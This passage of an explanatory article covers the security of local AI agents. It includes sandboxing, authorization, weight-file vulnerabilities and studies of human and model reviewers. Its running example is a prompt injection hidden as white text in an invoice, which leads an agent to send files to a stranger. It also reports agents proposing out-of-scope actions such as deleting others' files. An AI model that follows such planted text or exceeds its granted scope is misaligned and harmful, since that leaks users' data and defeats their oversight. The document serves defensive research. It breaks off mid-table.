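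An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes cookie banners, so they put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Comparing the banner with the page's underlying structure stopped some versions of the attack but missed others. A second model that checked the first one's answers didn't reliably separate fake banners from real ones, and the team also fooled it by altering the pixels of an advertisement. In the bookkeeper's case, a plan might include a branch that enters credit notes as negative amounts. A supplier could then trigger that branch by adding "credit note" to an invoice.

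CaMeL's policies would normally limit such damage, but Foerster and colleagues left them out of the screen version. A policy can check `send_email(to, subject, body)` by its arguments, but `click(412, 230)` could save an invoice or approve a payment, depending on what is at that position. For future work, the team suggests translating clicks into meaningful operations.

### One check for every route

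A narrow email operation achieves little if the agent can also click "Send" in the mail program. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls for agents to follow complete mediation, a rule from 1975 that the system must check every access to every object. This is harder when an agent can reach the same object in several ways.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) addresses the problem that an agent may be able to produce the same effect through a window, a typed command, an app's programming interface, a script or an MCP server. Under their protocol, whoever sets up the agent lists every route to every lasting effect. An adapter on each route translates requests into a standard description, with fields such as the operation, object, recipient and quantity. The same policy then applies to the description,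 whichever route the agent chose.

An approved request receives a ticket that works only for the approved route, such as a window or a typed command. If the agent gets approval to enter an invoice through a window but presents the ticket with a typed command, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to request approval again. The ticket is restricted this way because routes can have different defaults. For instance, the command might also mark the invoice as ready for payment. Just before the action, the system checks that the object and the permission haven't changed since approval.

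Afterwards, the program that performed the action must return a receipt. If the receipt is missing, the system records the result as unknown rather than failed. It also won't perform the same request twice, even by another route, which would prevent the duplicate entry that an agent can make after a slow save. The policy also considers earlier steps. If the agent reads a confidential document through a window and then sends its contents to an outsider through an MCP server, sending them counts as disclosure and needs permission for disclosure.

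Zhu and Wang built a reference version with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. It gave the expected result in all 1,732 scenarios. They also calculated how simpler controls would have done on the same scenarios:

| Control | Correct results |
|---|---|
| A check on the window interface only | 576 (33.3%) |
| One shared policy for all five interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

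The shared policy missed 292 cases in which the agent switched routes after approval, the object changed in the meantime, or permitted steps added up to a forbidden one.

The researchers built the scenarios to test the protocol's own rules, so the perfect score shows that the software follows those rules but doesn't measure resistance to a real attacker. The guarantee covers only routes on the list and excludes free-form shell commands, because an adapter can't work out everything an arbitrary command might do. The reference version receives requests from windows as completed forms with named fields, which an old accounting program that accepts only clicks and keystrokes doesn't supply. Zhu and Wang haven't released the code or the test records.

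### Programs that offer only windows

Like most desktop software, the bookkeeper's accounting program offers no operations that an agent can call. The typed interfaces in Windows and Android are still previews or experiments, and a company that stopped updating a program ten years ago won't add one. Critics can fairly say that an agent limited to narrow operations couldn't do most of the work people want a desktop agent to do.

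Sometimes a file can serve as the interface. Many accounting programs can import entries from a spreadsheet. The agent then needs only one operation, which adds a row with a supplier, a date and an amount. The bookkeeper checks the forty rows and imports the file herself, so the agent needs no access to the accounting program.

If the program has no import function, a developer can write a wrapper around its window. The wrapper gives the model an `enter_invoice` operation and uses fixed code to do the clicking. It finds the "New invoice" form through the accessibility tree, fills in the fields, reads them back and presses "Save". If the form differs from the one the code was written for, the wrapper stops. The model never sees the window and can't choose where to click, so it can't press the payment button.

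Such a wrapper works only if the program exposes usable accessibility data, and an update to the program can break it. The wrapper also becomes part of the trusted computing base, since a bug in it could enter wrong amounts even if the model behaves correctly. A firm that enters invoices every month may find a wrapper worth building, but someone who wants help with a different program each day won't.

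Even a good wrapper covers only the cases its developer foresaw. If an invoice has two tax rates and the operation accepts only one, the agent has to leave that invoice for the bookkeeper, while an agent with free use of the screen might find the right field. Developers will feel pressure to add broader operations, and each one gives a misled agent more ways to cause harm. Zhao and colleagues want to move tasks to narrow operations gradually, starting with those that a user can delegate and a system can describe and audit. They don't expect these operations to replace all applications.

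The bookkeeper can use both methods in one task. She can let the agent operate the accounting program on a separate desktop that has no mail account and only the network access the program needs. The agent then passes the text of the summary to a broker outside that desktop, and the broker can email only the owner. Even if the agent follows the white text, it can't email the stranger. It can still approve a payment by clicking the wrong button, unless its accounting login lacks permission to do so.

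## Which parts belong inside the sandbox: the model, the agent program or its tools

A sandbox can enclose only the commands the model asks for, the whole agent program, or both the agent program and the inference engine. Codex and Claude Code confine only the commands. Some developers sandbox the entire agent program because they don't want to rely on its code. Others also confine the engine because a malicious weight file could take it over.

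| What the sandboxes enclose | What the user still has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | The agent program, its extensions and the engine | A bug in the agent program exposes all her files |
| Agent program and commands | The engine | A malicious weight file takes over the engine |
| Agent program, commands and engine | The sandboxes, the kernel and the graphics driver | The agent misuses access that the task needs, such as mail |

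### Confining only the commands

Like the built-in file tools, Claude Code's web tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) are outside its sandbox, according to Anthropic. The list of hosts that shell commands may contact doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. Local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. If the bookkeeper installs a local MCP server that reads PDFs, an invoice that exploits a bug in that server could give an attacker access to her tax returns even with the sandbox on.

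*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes from the company Prime Radiant that close part of this gap. The agent program runs on the user's Mac as usual. It sends each command to a sandbox server on the same machine, which runs the command in a separate Linux system. One prototype emulates a PC inside Node.js, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses the emulator QEMU. All three use the same protocol, so each works with Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi.

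In the example with Pi, the user turns off the agent's built-in tools. Replacement tools read and edit files inside the Linux system, which contains only the folders the user chose to share. The network is off unless the user starts a proxy with a list of allowed hosts. The proxy can also add passwords and keys to outgoing requests, so neither the agent nor its commands hold them.

Prime Radiant decided against running the agent inside the sandbox. Willison explains that an agent outside the sandbox can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and that the boundary is easier to audit. On the bookkeeper's laptop, a command triggered by the white text couldn't rewrite the agent program's permission settings. But the agent program would still have her full access, so any serious bug in it would put all her files at risk.

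### The OpenClaw audit

The local agent OpenClaw has had many such bugs. Zhang and colleagues found 602 security advisories published in its repository between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They kept the 446 for which they could recover vulnerable source code in a language their tools could scan. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity. The most common type, with 77 cases, let someone bypass an authorization check.

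The audit sorts the flaws into five classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text enters the prompt or the agent's memory as if it were trusted | The name of a folder becomes part of the agent's standing instructions |
| Tool and skill execution | Unchecked data reaches the shell, the disk or the loader for add-ons | A tool argument contains an extra command |
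| Permission and isolation | An action reaches beyond its allowed area | A file tool follows a link out of the permitted folder |
| Network and communication | A request or log entry exposes data | An error message includes a password |
| Authentication and authorization | A caller gets access without a proper check | A function allows requests by default |

Every part of the agent program has all of the program's permissions, and nothing inside the program separates one part from another. The code that writes error messages doesn't need to open the bookkeeper's documents, but a bug in that code can expose them.

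Zhang and colleagues also tested whether developers could find these flaws automatically. They wrote new rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using the 229 advisories from before April. They then ran the scanners once on the 217 later ones.

| Scanner | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

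Standard rules target mistakes typical of web applications, which partly explains their poor results. The new rules did especially well on links that lead out of a permitted folder: Semgrep found 13 of the 15 known cases with them, and none without them. These rates are somewhat inflated, because a detection counted if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw.

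On OpenClaw's current code, the new rules produced 3,473 warnings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each tool, and only three in each sample (12%) matched the pattern the rule was meant to find. The rules are also poor at detecting mistakes that look like correct code, such as a list of forbidden commands with one command missing.

The audit covers only one program, and the 602 advisories in fifteen weeks may partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws. The audit also doesn't show how often anyone exploited those flaws. Still, it is a good reason not to give an agent program the user's full access, since scanners miss many flaws and report the rest among many false alarms.

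### Confining the whole agent program

*Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix* (Stapelberg, 2026) describes running coding agents in virtual machines that contain no personal files. If malware takes over an agent, Stapelberg can delete the virtual machine and start again. This works whether the malware came through a command, a hook or a bug in the agent program, because the agent program and everything it runs are inside the virtual machine.

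In *The Sandboxed Local Agent*, Winkler runs the agent program, Qwen Code, inside a sandbox and the model outside it, in a server on the same Mac. The agent reaches the model through a single proxied port and can read and write only in a chosen working folder. Winkler uses nono, a tool built on the macOS sandbox Seatbelt, instead of a virtual machine, which would take memory that the model may need. Winkler rejected another agent program, OpenCode, because its persistent shared server would have made it unclear what the sandbox contained.

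Winkler tests the result by trying to reach the network, open files outside the folder, follow links out of it, and use the clipboard and the screen. Such tests are useful to anyone writing a sandbox profile, because a mistake may otherwise go unnoticed until something exploits it.

If one sandbox holds everything, the model's commands run beside the agent program and may be able to change its settings or logs. Combining Winkler's and Willison's designs could solve this. The agent program would run in a sandbox with two local connections, one to the model and one to a separate sandbox for commands. A command from a misled model then couldn't alter the agent program, and a bug in the agent program couldn't expose the user's tax returns.

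### Weight files and the programs that load them

The provider of a remote model has to protect the inference engine, but a local model's engine runs on the user's computer, often under the user's own account, and loads large files from strangers.

Some weight files can contain code. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. PyTorch added a mode that is meant to load only the weights, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) records a flaw in that mode, fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0, that let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code.

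Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this danger by storing only numbers and a simple description of them. An outside audit found no critical flaw that would let such a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

Most local engines use another format, GGUF, which packs weights and descriptive data into one file. The engine llama.cpp reads it, and *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) notes that Ollama, LM Studio and almost every other local tool use llama.cpp at their core. A flaw in llama.cpp can therefore affect all of them.

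GGUF files can cause harm in two ways. First, the file lists the sizes of its parts, and an engine that uses a false size without checking it may read or write outside the memory it has set aside. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes such a flaw in llama.cpp, left by an incomplete fix for a similar bug in 2025. Second, the file can contain a chat template, a small script that arranges messages into the model's prompt. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* describes an older flaw in llama-cpp-python, the Python interface to llama.cpp, that let a malicious template run any code.

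Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, fed llama.cpp more than 12 million automatically altered GGUF files over 24 hours and saw no crash or memory error. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, five of them still unpatched on 1 June. These results don't contradict each other, because Tokarev and Itach also searched parts of the engine beyond its file reader, and a day of random changes can miss a flaw that needs a particular combination of values.

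These are mostly familiar kinds of bug. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 advisories for packages related to language models and found no type of coding weakness specific to them. The most common type was code injection. Ordinary sandboxing therefore suits the engine well. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users to always run untrusted models in a container or virtual machine.

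Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* require a sandbox for any model that processes complex untrusted data, such as images or audio, because decoding that data is risky. Splitting plain text into tokens doesn't count as complex processing. By that standard, an agent that looks at screenshots of invoices needs more protection around its engine than one that receives only extracted text. Chrome's developers trust a model file as much as Chrome's other code if Chrome can verify where the model came from.

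Under the guidelines, developers should also assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output. Even perfect isolation of the engine doesn't prevent this. The white text can still make the model output a request to email forty invoices, so the agent program and its tools need their own limits.

### The local server and what it remembers

An engine that listens on a port usually serves any program on the computer. In Ollama, the functions for creating and uploading models don't require a password. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach them, but some users open the port to other computers.

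Two official notices from 2026 concern these functions. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw that let a crafted weight file expose the server's memory. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, couldn't reach Ollama's developers, and no patch existed when it published the notice in April. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* covers a similar flaw, fixed in Ollama 0.17.1, that could reveal keys and conversations.

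Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the second flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Ibrahim and colleagues found 32,723 publicly reachable servers on 4 July. Neither figure is a firm total. With its default settings, Ollama on a laptop wouldn't be reachable from the internet.

The engine may also keep text the user thinks is gone. Ibrahim and colleagues found 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in the server's memory after each request. After twelve people used one server in turn, the researchers recovered text from eleven of them. By default, LM Studio also wrote prompts to an unencrypted log, where they remained for days. Turning off one setting stopped this. The team found no such copies on disk from Ollama.

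If the bookkeeper uses LM Studio with that setting on, the log could contain the text of last month's invoices. A command sandbox that allows reading most of the disk would let a misled agent run a command that opens the log. The sandboxing therefore needs to protect the engine's files from the agent, as well as the rest of the computer from the engine.

Sharing one engine between programs adds another risk. Ibrahim and colleagues gave two users separate keys to a llama.cpp server that could save conversations. The second user restored the first user's saved conversation in all 200 trials, because the server checked that each key was valid but not who owned the conversation. An agent that shares such a server with the bookkeeper's private chat program might be able to restore her chats the same way.

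### An agent with no internet connection

An agent program that uses a remote model needs a connection to the model's provider, while a local engine needs the internet only to download models and updates. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 205 Ollama sessions without network access and saw no attempts to make outside connections.

The bookkeeper can therefore download a model, check that it works and then cut off the engine, the agent program and its commands from the network together. This protects the invoices better than only running the model locally. A misled model, a malicious MCP server or a bug in the agent program can still read the folder, but can't send its contents directly to the stranger. Being offline also helps against the flaw in CERT/CC's notice, because an attacker would use Ollama's upload function to collect the leaked memory.

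A program with no internet connection of its own can still send data out indirectly. It can hide the data in the names of websites it looks up, and the computer's name service may pass those lookups to the internet. Winkler explains how to block these lookups. The agent could also use a connected program, such as the bookkeeper's mail program, so it must not control a desktop where one is running.

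### Models built into the operating system

Phones and newer computers increasingly come with a model that apps share. Android runs its model, Gemini Nano, in a system service called AICore. Android Developers' *Gemini Nano* explains that only certain system packages can connect to AICore directly. The service has no direct internet access, so a separate open-source program downloads its models. AICore also keeps no record of requests or answers after processing them.

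Separating the code that reads private data from the app can reduce what the app needs to see. In an example from the Android Developers Blog (2024), a keyboard suggests replies to a message. The code that reads the conversation runs in a sandbox and communicates with the model there, so the keyboard app doesn't have to read the conversation itself. The sandbox's design, described in *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), lets results out only through the system's own interface or through functions that require permission.

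Apple's Foundation Models framework gives apps a model with about three billion parameters. According to Crosley's *Foundation Models On-Device LLM*, the model can reach the user's data only through functions that the app supplies as tools. Microsoft has built a small model called Phi Silica into some Windows computers, and apps call it through Windows instead of loading their own weights.

With a built-in model, the bookkeeper doesn't need to download a weight file from a stranger or run a server on an open port, but she also can't choose a stronger model. The separation ends once the model's answer reaches the app. If an agent program uses Apple's model and offers it a tool that runs shell commands, those commands are as dangerous as with any other model.

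### Getting access to the graphics processor

A local model of useful size usually needs the graphics processor to run at a practical speed, which makes the engine harder to confine than most programs. The graphics driver gives programs close access to the hardware through a large and complicated set of calls. A virtual machine normally has only a simulated display card. The user can assign it the real card, but then the host can't use that card, which is a problem if the computer has only one.

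Process sandboxes can block the graphics processor too. In *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a Mac user describes using the agent Codex to transcribe video with a local speech model. Ordinary scripts worked inside the Codex sandbox, but the speech model couldn't reach the graphics processor, so Codex requested approval to run it outside. That worked, but each approval interrupts a job meant to run unattended, and the program that reads the media files then runs without a sandbox. The user was considering a separate Mac just for this work.

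One workaround is to filter the calls to the driver. gVisor is a sandbox that handles most of a container's system calls itself, so they don't reach the host's kernel. Its nvproxy component passes on only those calls to the Nvidia driver that are on a permitted list. The driver still runs on the host, so a bug in a permitted call could let a program escape. The list can also be broad, as in an example setup for agents from gVisor (2026) that allows every category of driver function.

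Another option is to leave the engine outside the agent's sandbox and connect the two through one channel, as Winkler does, so that the agent never touches the graphics driver. NVIDIA's OpenShell offers a simpler setup, in which the agent and a local engine can share one sandbox that has access to the graphics card and blocks outgoing connections by default. But a malicious command in a shared sandbox may also be able to reach the graphics driver.

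### Brendan Long's workstation

In *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup*, Long (2026) combines several of these methods on a Linux workstation with one 8-gigabyte Nvidia card. Long runs Claude Code with all permission prompts turned off and worries mainly about accidents and malicious software packages. The worst outcome would be malware that breaks through the kernel, records keystrokes and steals the passwords in Long's password manager.

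| Part | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, browser and passwords | Long's own account | Long's personal files and the internet |
| Claude Code and its commands | A virtual machine, without administrator rights | The internet, the agents' own keys, and one port on the graphics container |
| Machine learning jobs | A gVisor container under a separate account | The internet, one online storage area, and the graphics card through nvproxy |
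| Public speech server | A gVisor container | Requests from outside and the speech worker, but not the graphics card |
| Speech worker, which runs the model | Another gVisor container | The graphics card and the speech server, but no network |

Assigning the graphics card to the virtual machine would have left Long without a usable desktop, so an agent that needs the card submits a job to the graphics container over an encrypted connection. To reach Long's account, a malicious package in the virtual machine would have to get through either the hypervisor or both the container and the driver's filter.

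The virtual machine needs an internet connection because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. It also holds keys for GitHub and other services, which malware inside the machine could use. Long accepts this risk but limits each key's permissions and spending.

The speech worker is a better pattern for a local language model. The public server, written in the memory-safe language Rust, converts text into a list of numbers that stand for sounds. The worker checks each list, runs the model and returns audio. An attacker who took over the worker would have no network connection to send anything through. A language model could work the same way, but the text it returns may contain requests for actions, and the agent program would still have to check every one.

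For the bookkeeper's laptop, the pattern suggests these limits:

```
engine         weight files (read-only), graphics processor, no internet
agent program  Invoices (read-only), Invoice-work, connection to the engine
commands       Invoices (read-only), Invoice-work, no network
```

If the agent has to operate the accounting program in a virtual machine, the agent program can run there too, while the engine stays on the host with the graphics card. The bookkeeper then has to let the virtual machine reach the engine's port, which Ollama normally keeps closed to other machines. A firewall rule should admit only the virtual machine. If she opens the port on every network connection, anyone on the office network may be able to use the engine and exploit its flaws.

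## Who should authorize an action: the user, a second model or a written policy

Someone has to set each limit on the bookkeeper's agent, such as which folder it may read and which addresses it may write to. The bookkeeper can approve or refuse each request herself, but she may click "yes" without reading it. A second model can read every request, but it has to infer what she wanted. A policy written in advance always gives the same answer to the same request, but that answer may be wrong in cases its author didn't foresee.

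An authorizer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Judging an authorizer requires both rates, because one that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people click without reading. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads approves 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests, which may or may not include the harmful one.

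The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

To measure how often people miss harmful requests, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

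Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but most testers missed the command even when they were fresh. They were busy coding, and the dangerous command appeared only once and didn't threaten anyone's real files. People may take more care with their own work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing the prompts.

People catch more harmful requests when reviewing is their only task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers each use one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests from an agent, six of them harmful. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that harmless-looking file to the auditor.

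| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

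Better information accounts for most of the improvement. The difference between the last two screens is small and could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, though they saw only twelve requests and could expect half of them to be harmful.

Prompts in real products often show less than the last two screens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports had both problems.

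A reviewer's confidence does not reliably indicate accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people program with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. The participants readily noticed defects that made a visible check fail, but when the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident.

Asking for approval less often might help reviewers save their attention for the requests that matter. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. Dangerous actions got through 57% of the time when the guard asked about every action and 42% when it asked about 64% of them. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the simulation shows only that asking more often can let more dangerous actions through. The choice of what to skip also matters. *Approve What, Exactly?*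 (2026), which also used an assumed fatigue model, tested a policy that asks only about amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions the policy no longer asked about.

### How often a second model errs

Published results for model reviewers range from excellent to worse than useless.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
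| Claude Code, actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, artificial data thefts | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Claude Code, the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Claude Code, vague requests (April) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Claude Code, vague requests (November) | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, vague requests (November) | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
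| Qwen Code, vague requests (November) | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

Anthropic ran the first three tests. The 52 harmful actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the first two tests, as in the product, the reviewer saw neither the agent's explanations nor the tools' results. The reviewer did worse on the 52 cases when Anthropic included both.

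Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the April test for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests with clear goals but unclear limits, such as which files a cleanup may delete. The 70.3% covers only actions the reviewer saw. Of all the actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which Claude Code allows without review. When those edits are included, 81% of the agent's out-of-scope actions got through.

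In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products with the same requests and investigated why the reviewers failed. In one case, the user asks an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results.

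A stronger reviewing model can't make up for a missing written rule. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions when Yang and colleagues repeated the test, and a stronger OpenAI model missed 82. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to do much better only because it declined to answer every request that reached the reviewer's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, naming whose objects the agent could change and in which part of the system. The reviewers judged the same actions again:

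| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. These figures show the best case, because the added sentences contained the rules the researchers used to mark the answers, and a real user would forget some of those rules.

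This explains much of the gap between Anthropic's results and the later ones. A reviewer that doesn't know the user can recognise an obviously dangerous command, but not a breach of a limit she never stated. Even in Anthropic's cases, the reviewer usually saw the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The user still has an advantage in judging this, provided she reads the approval request.

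Reviewers also give inconsistent answers. The same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses by Claude Code's reviewer on three occasions.

Some failures come from commands whose text doesn't show all their effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The tool also overwrites the project's source code, and Claude Code's reviewer allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and showing the reviewer a short report of its effects. With the report, the median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without it.

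Anthropic also commissioned a test with 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against its newest models with the reviewer on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without the reviewer or other safeguards, so the test is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. Willison wants more independent confirmation before treating the problem as solved.

### What people write when they write the rules

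A written rule can be too broad from the start. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run any other program. A user who adds "allow Python" to stop repeated permission requests has approved nearly everything. Auto mode therefore does not apply these rules.

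Broad permissions to run commands seem less common in published configurations. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found them in 67 of 2,660 public agent setups, or 2.5%. People may publish stricter settings than they use, and the setups weren't a random sample.

Rules can also postpone the decision by requiring the assistant to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve each action, and a second answered only the requests that a model passed on. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

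The first group blocked 60% of the excess actions, the second 54% and the third 40%. Of the 140 rules in the third group, 114 were "ask", so the user still made most decisions, and approved two thirds of the excess actions. Fatigue alone doesn't explain this, because the group that answered all 18 prompts approved fewer. Some participants may also have wanted a lounge pass, especially as it cost them nothing. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing rules.

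### Policies written by a model

A model can write a policy for each task, which saves the user work but introduces errors she may not notice. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model turn plain-language rules into policy code in one attempt. The model got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong, sometimes by leaving out the line that would forbid the action. It also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that depended on who owned something. For example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" could become a rule for every nurse. The faulty code still ran, so a syntax check wouldn't have caught the errors.

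Even so, such policies can stop many attacks. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes results for Progent, which writes a policy for the task and can later tighten it, but needs the user's approval to expand it. Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted instructions. Another system, Conseca, writes its policy from trusted information only, and its agent completed 60% of 20 Linux tasks.

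Newer designs give the model less freedom. In *Trident* (2026), people write the policy templates, and the model can select and narrow them but not widen them. If the user says "at most $2,500", the model can lower a payment limit to that amount. MetaPermit has the model answer five fixed questions about each tool call, including whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. For the bookkeeper's agent, the answer to that question should be no when the call uses the stranger's address. Ma and colleagues report that decisions were 31% more consistent than when a model decides directly, with no malicious tool calls in their tests. The open-weight models they used are far too large for an ordinary laptop.

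### Learning a policy from a run

Some sandboxes draft a policy by recording what the agent does. Greywall, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, has a learning mode that uses a system-call recorder on Linux and a security event log on macOS. Such tools generally record the files and hosts a run uses and propose rules that allow them. The user reviews the draft and enforces it on later runs.

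A policy drafted from a recording permits what the agent did, which may differ from what the task needed. Suppose the bookkeeper records October's run while the bad invoice is in the folder. The agent follows the instructions in the white text and uploads the files to the stranger's server, so the draft lists that server as a permitted destination. If she doesn't notice that line, the policy will allow the same theft every month. Similarly, if the agent mistakenly opens her tax folder while looking for an invoice, the draft will let it do so again.

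The recording also covers only what happened during it. If October had no credit notes, the policy may block the template that the agent needs for one in November. A tool can avoid some of these failures by allowing a whole folder instead of only the recorded files, but then it also allows files that no run has needed.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, developed a test that could help prune such a policy. It removes one permission, runs the same task again and checks whether the result is still correct. If it is, that task didn't need the permission. When used on instruction files for coding agents, the test detected all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. In the bookkeeper's case, the forty entries would come out right without access to the stranger's server, so she could delete the rule allowing that access. The test can't detect misuse of a permission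 the task does need, such as access to the mail server.

*ActGov* (2026) checks each revised policy against fixed prohibitions before using it, so a bad run can't lead the system to permit an action its designers have ruled out.

Learning from a user's approvals has the same weakness. Yan suggests that after someone repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than preference. A rule based on such approvals would keep allowing messages that the user hadn't properly considered.

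### How many harmful requests get through

The effect of these rates depends on how many requests an agent makes. The following calculation assumes 200 requests a day, 250 working days a year and one harmful request in 1,000. The last figure is illustrative, because the true rate will vary with the work and the model.

```
harmful requests per year = 200 × 250 × 0.001 = 50
missed per year           = 50 × miss rate
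```

A user who missed harmful requests as often as the testers did, 86.4% of the time, would approve about 43 of them a year. A reviewer that missed 11%, as Claude Code's did on the same commands, would approve between five and six. A reviewer that missed 80%, as Qwen Code's did on vague requests, would approve 40.

Having the user also check the commands that the model allows would add little at these rates. The testers refused only six of those commands, so the model and testers together would have missed 10.4%, compared with 11% for the model alone.

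A reviewer's false blocks, where it stops harmless actions, also matter. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions a day, a reviewer with a 0.4% false-block rate stops less than one a day on average. With Claude Code's 37% rate on vague requests, the reviewer would stop about 74 a day, and most users would soon turn it off.

A sandbox can remove most of the requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running sandboxed commands without asking reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. That would leave 32 of the 200 daily requests. What happens to the harmful ones depends on where they fall:

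| Sandbox | Harmful actions per year, user reviews (86.4% missed) | Model reviews (11% missed) | Model reviews vague requests (80% missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 5.5 | 40.0 |
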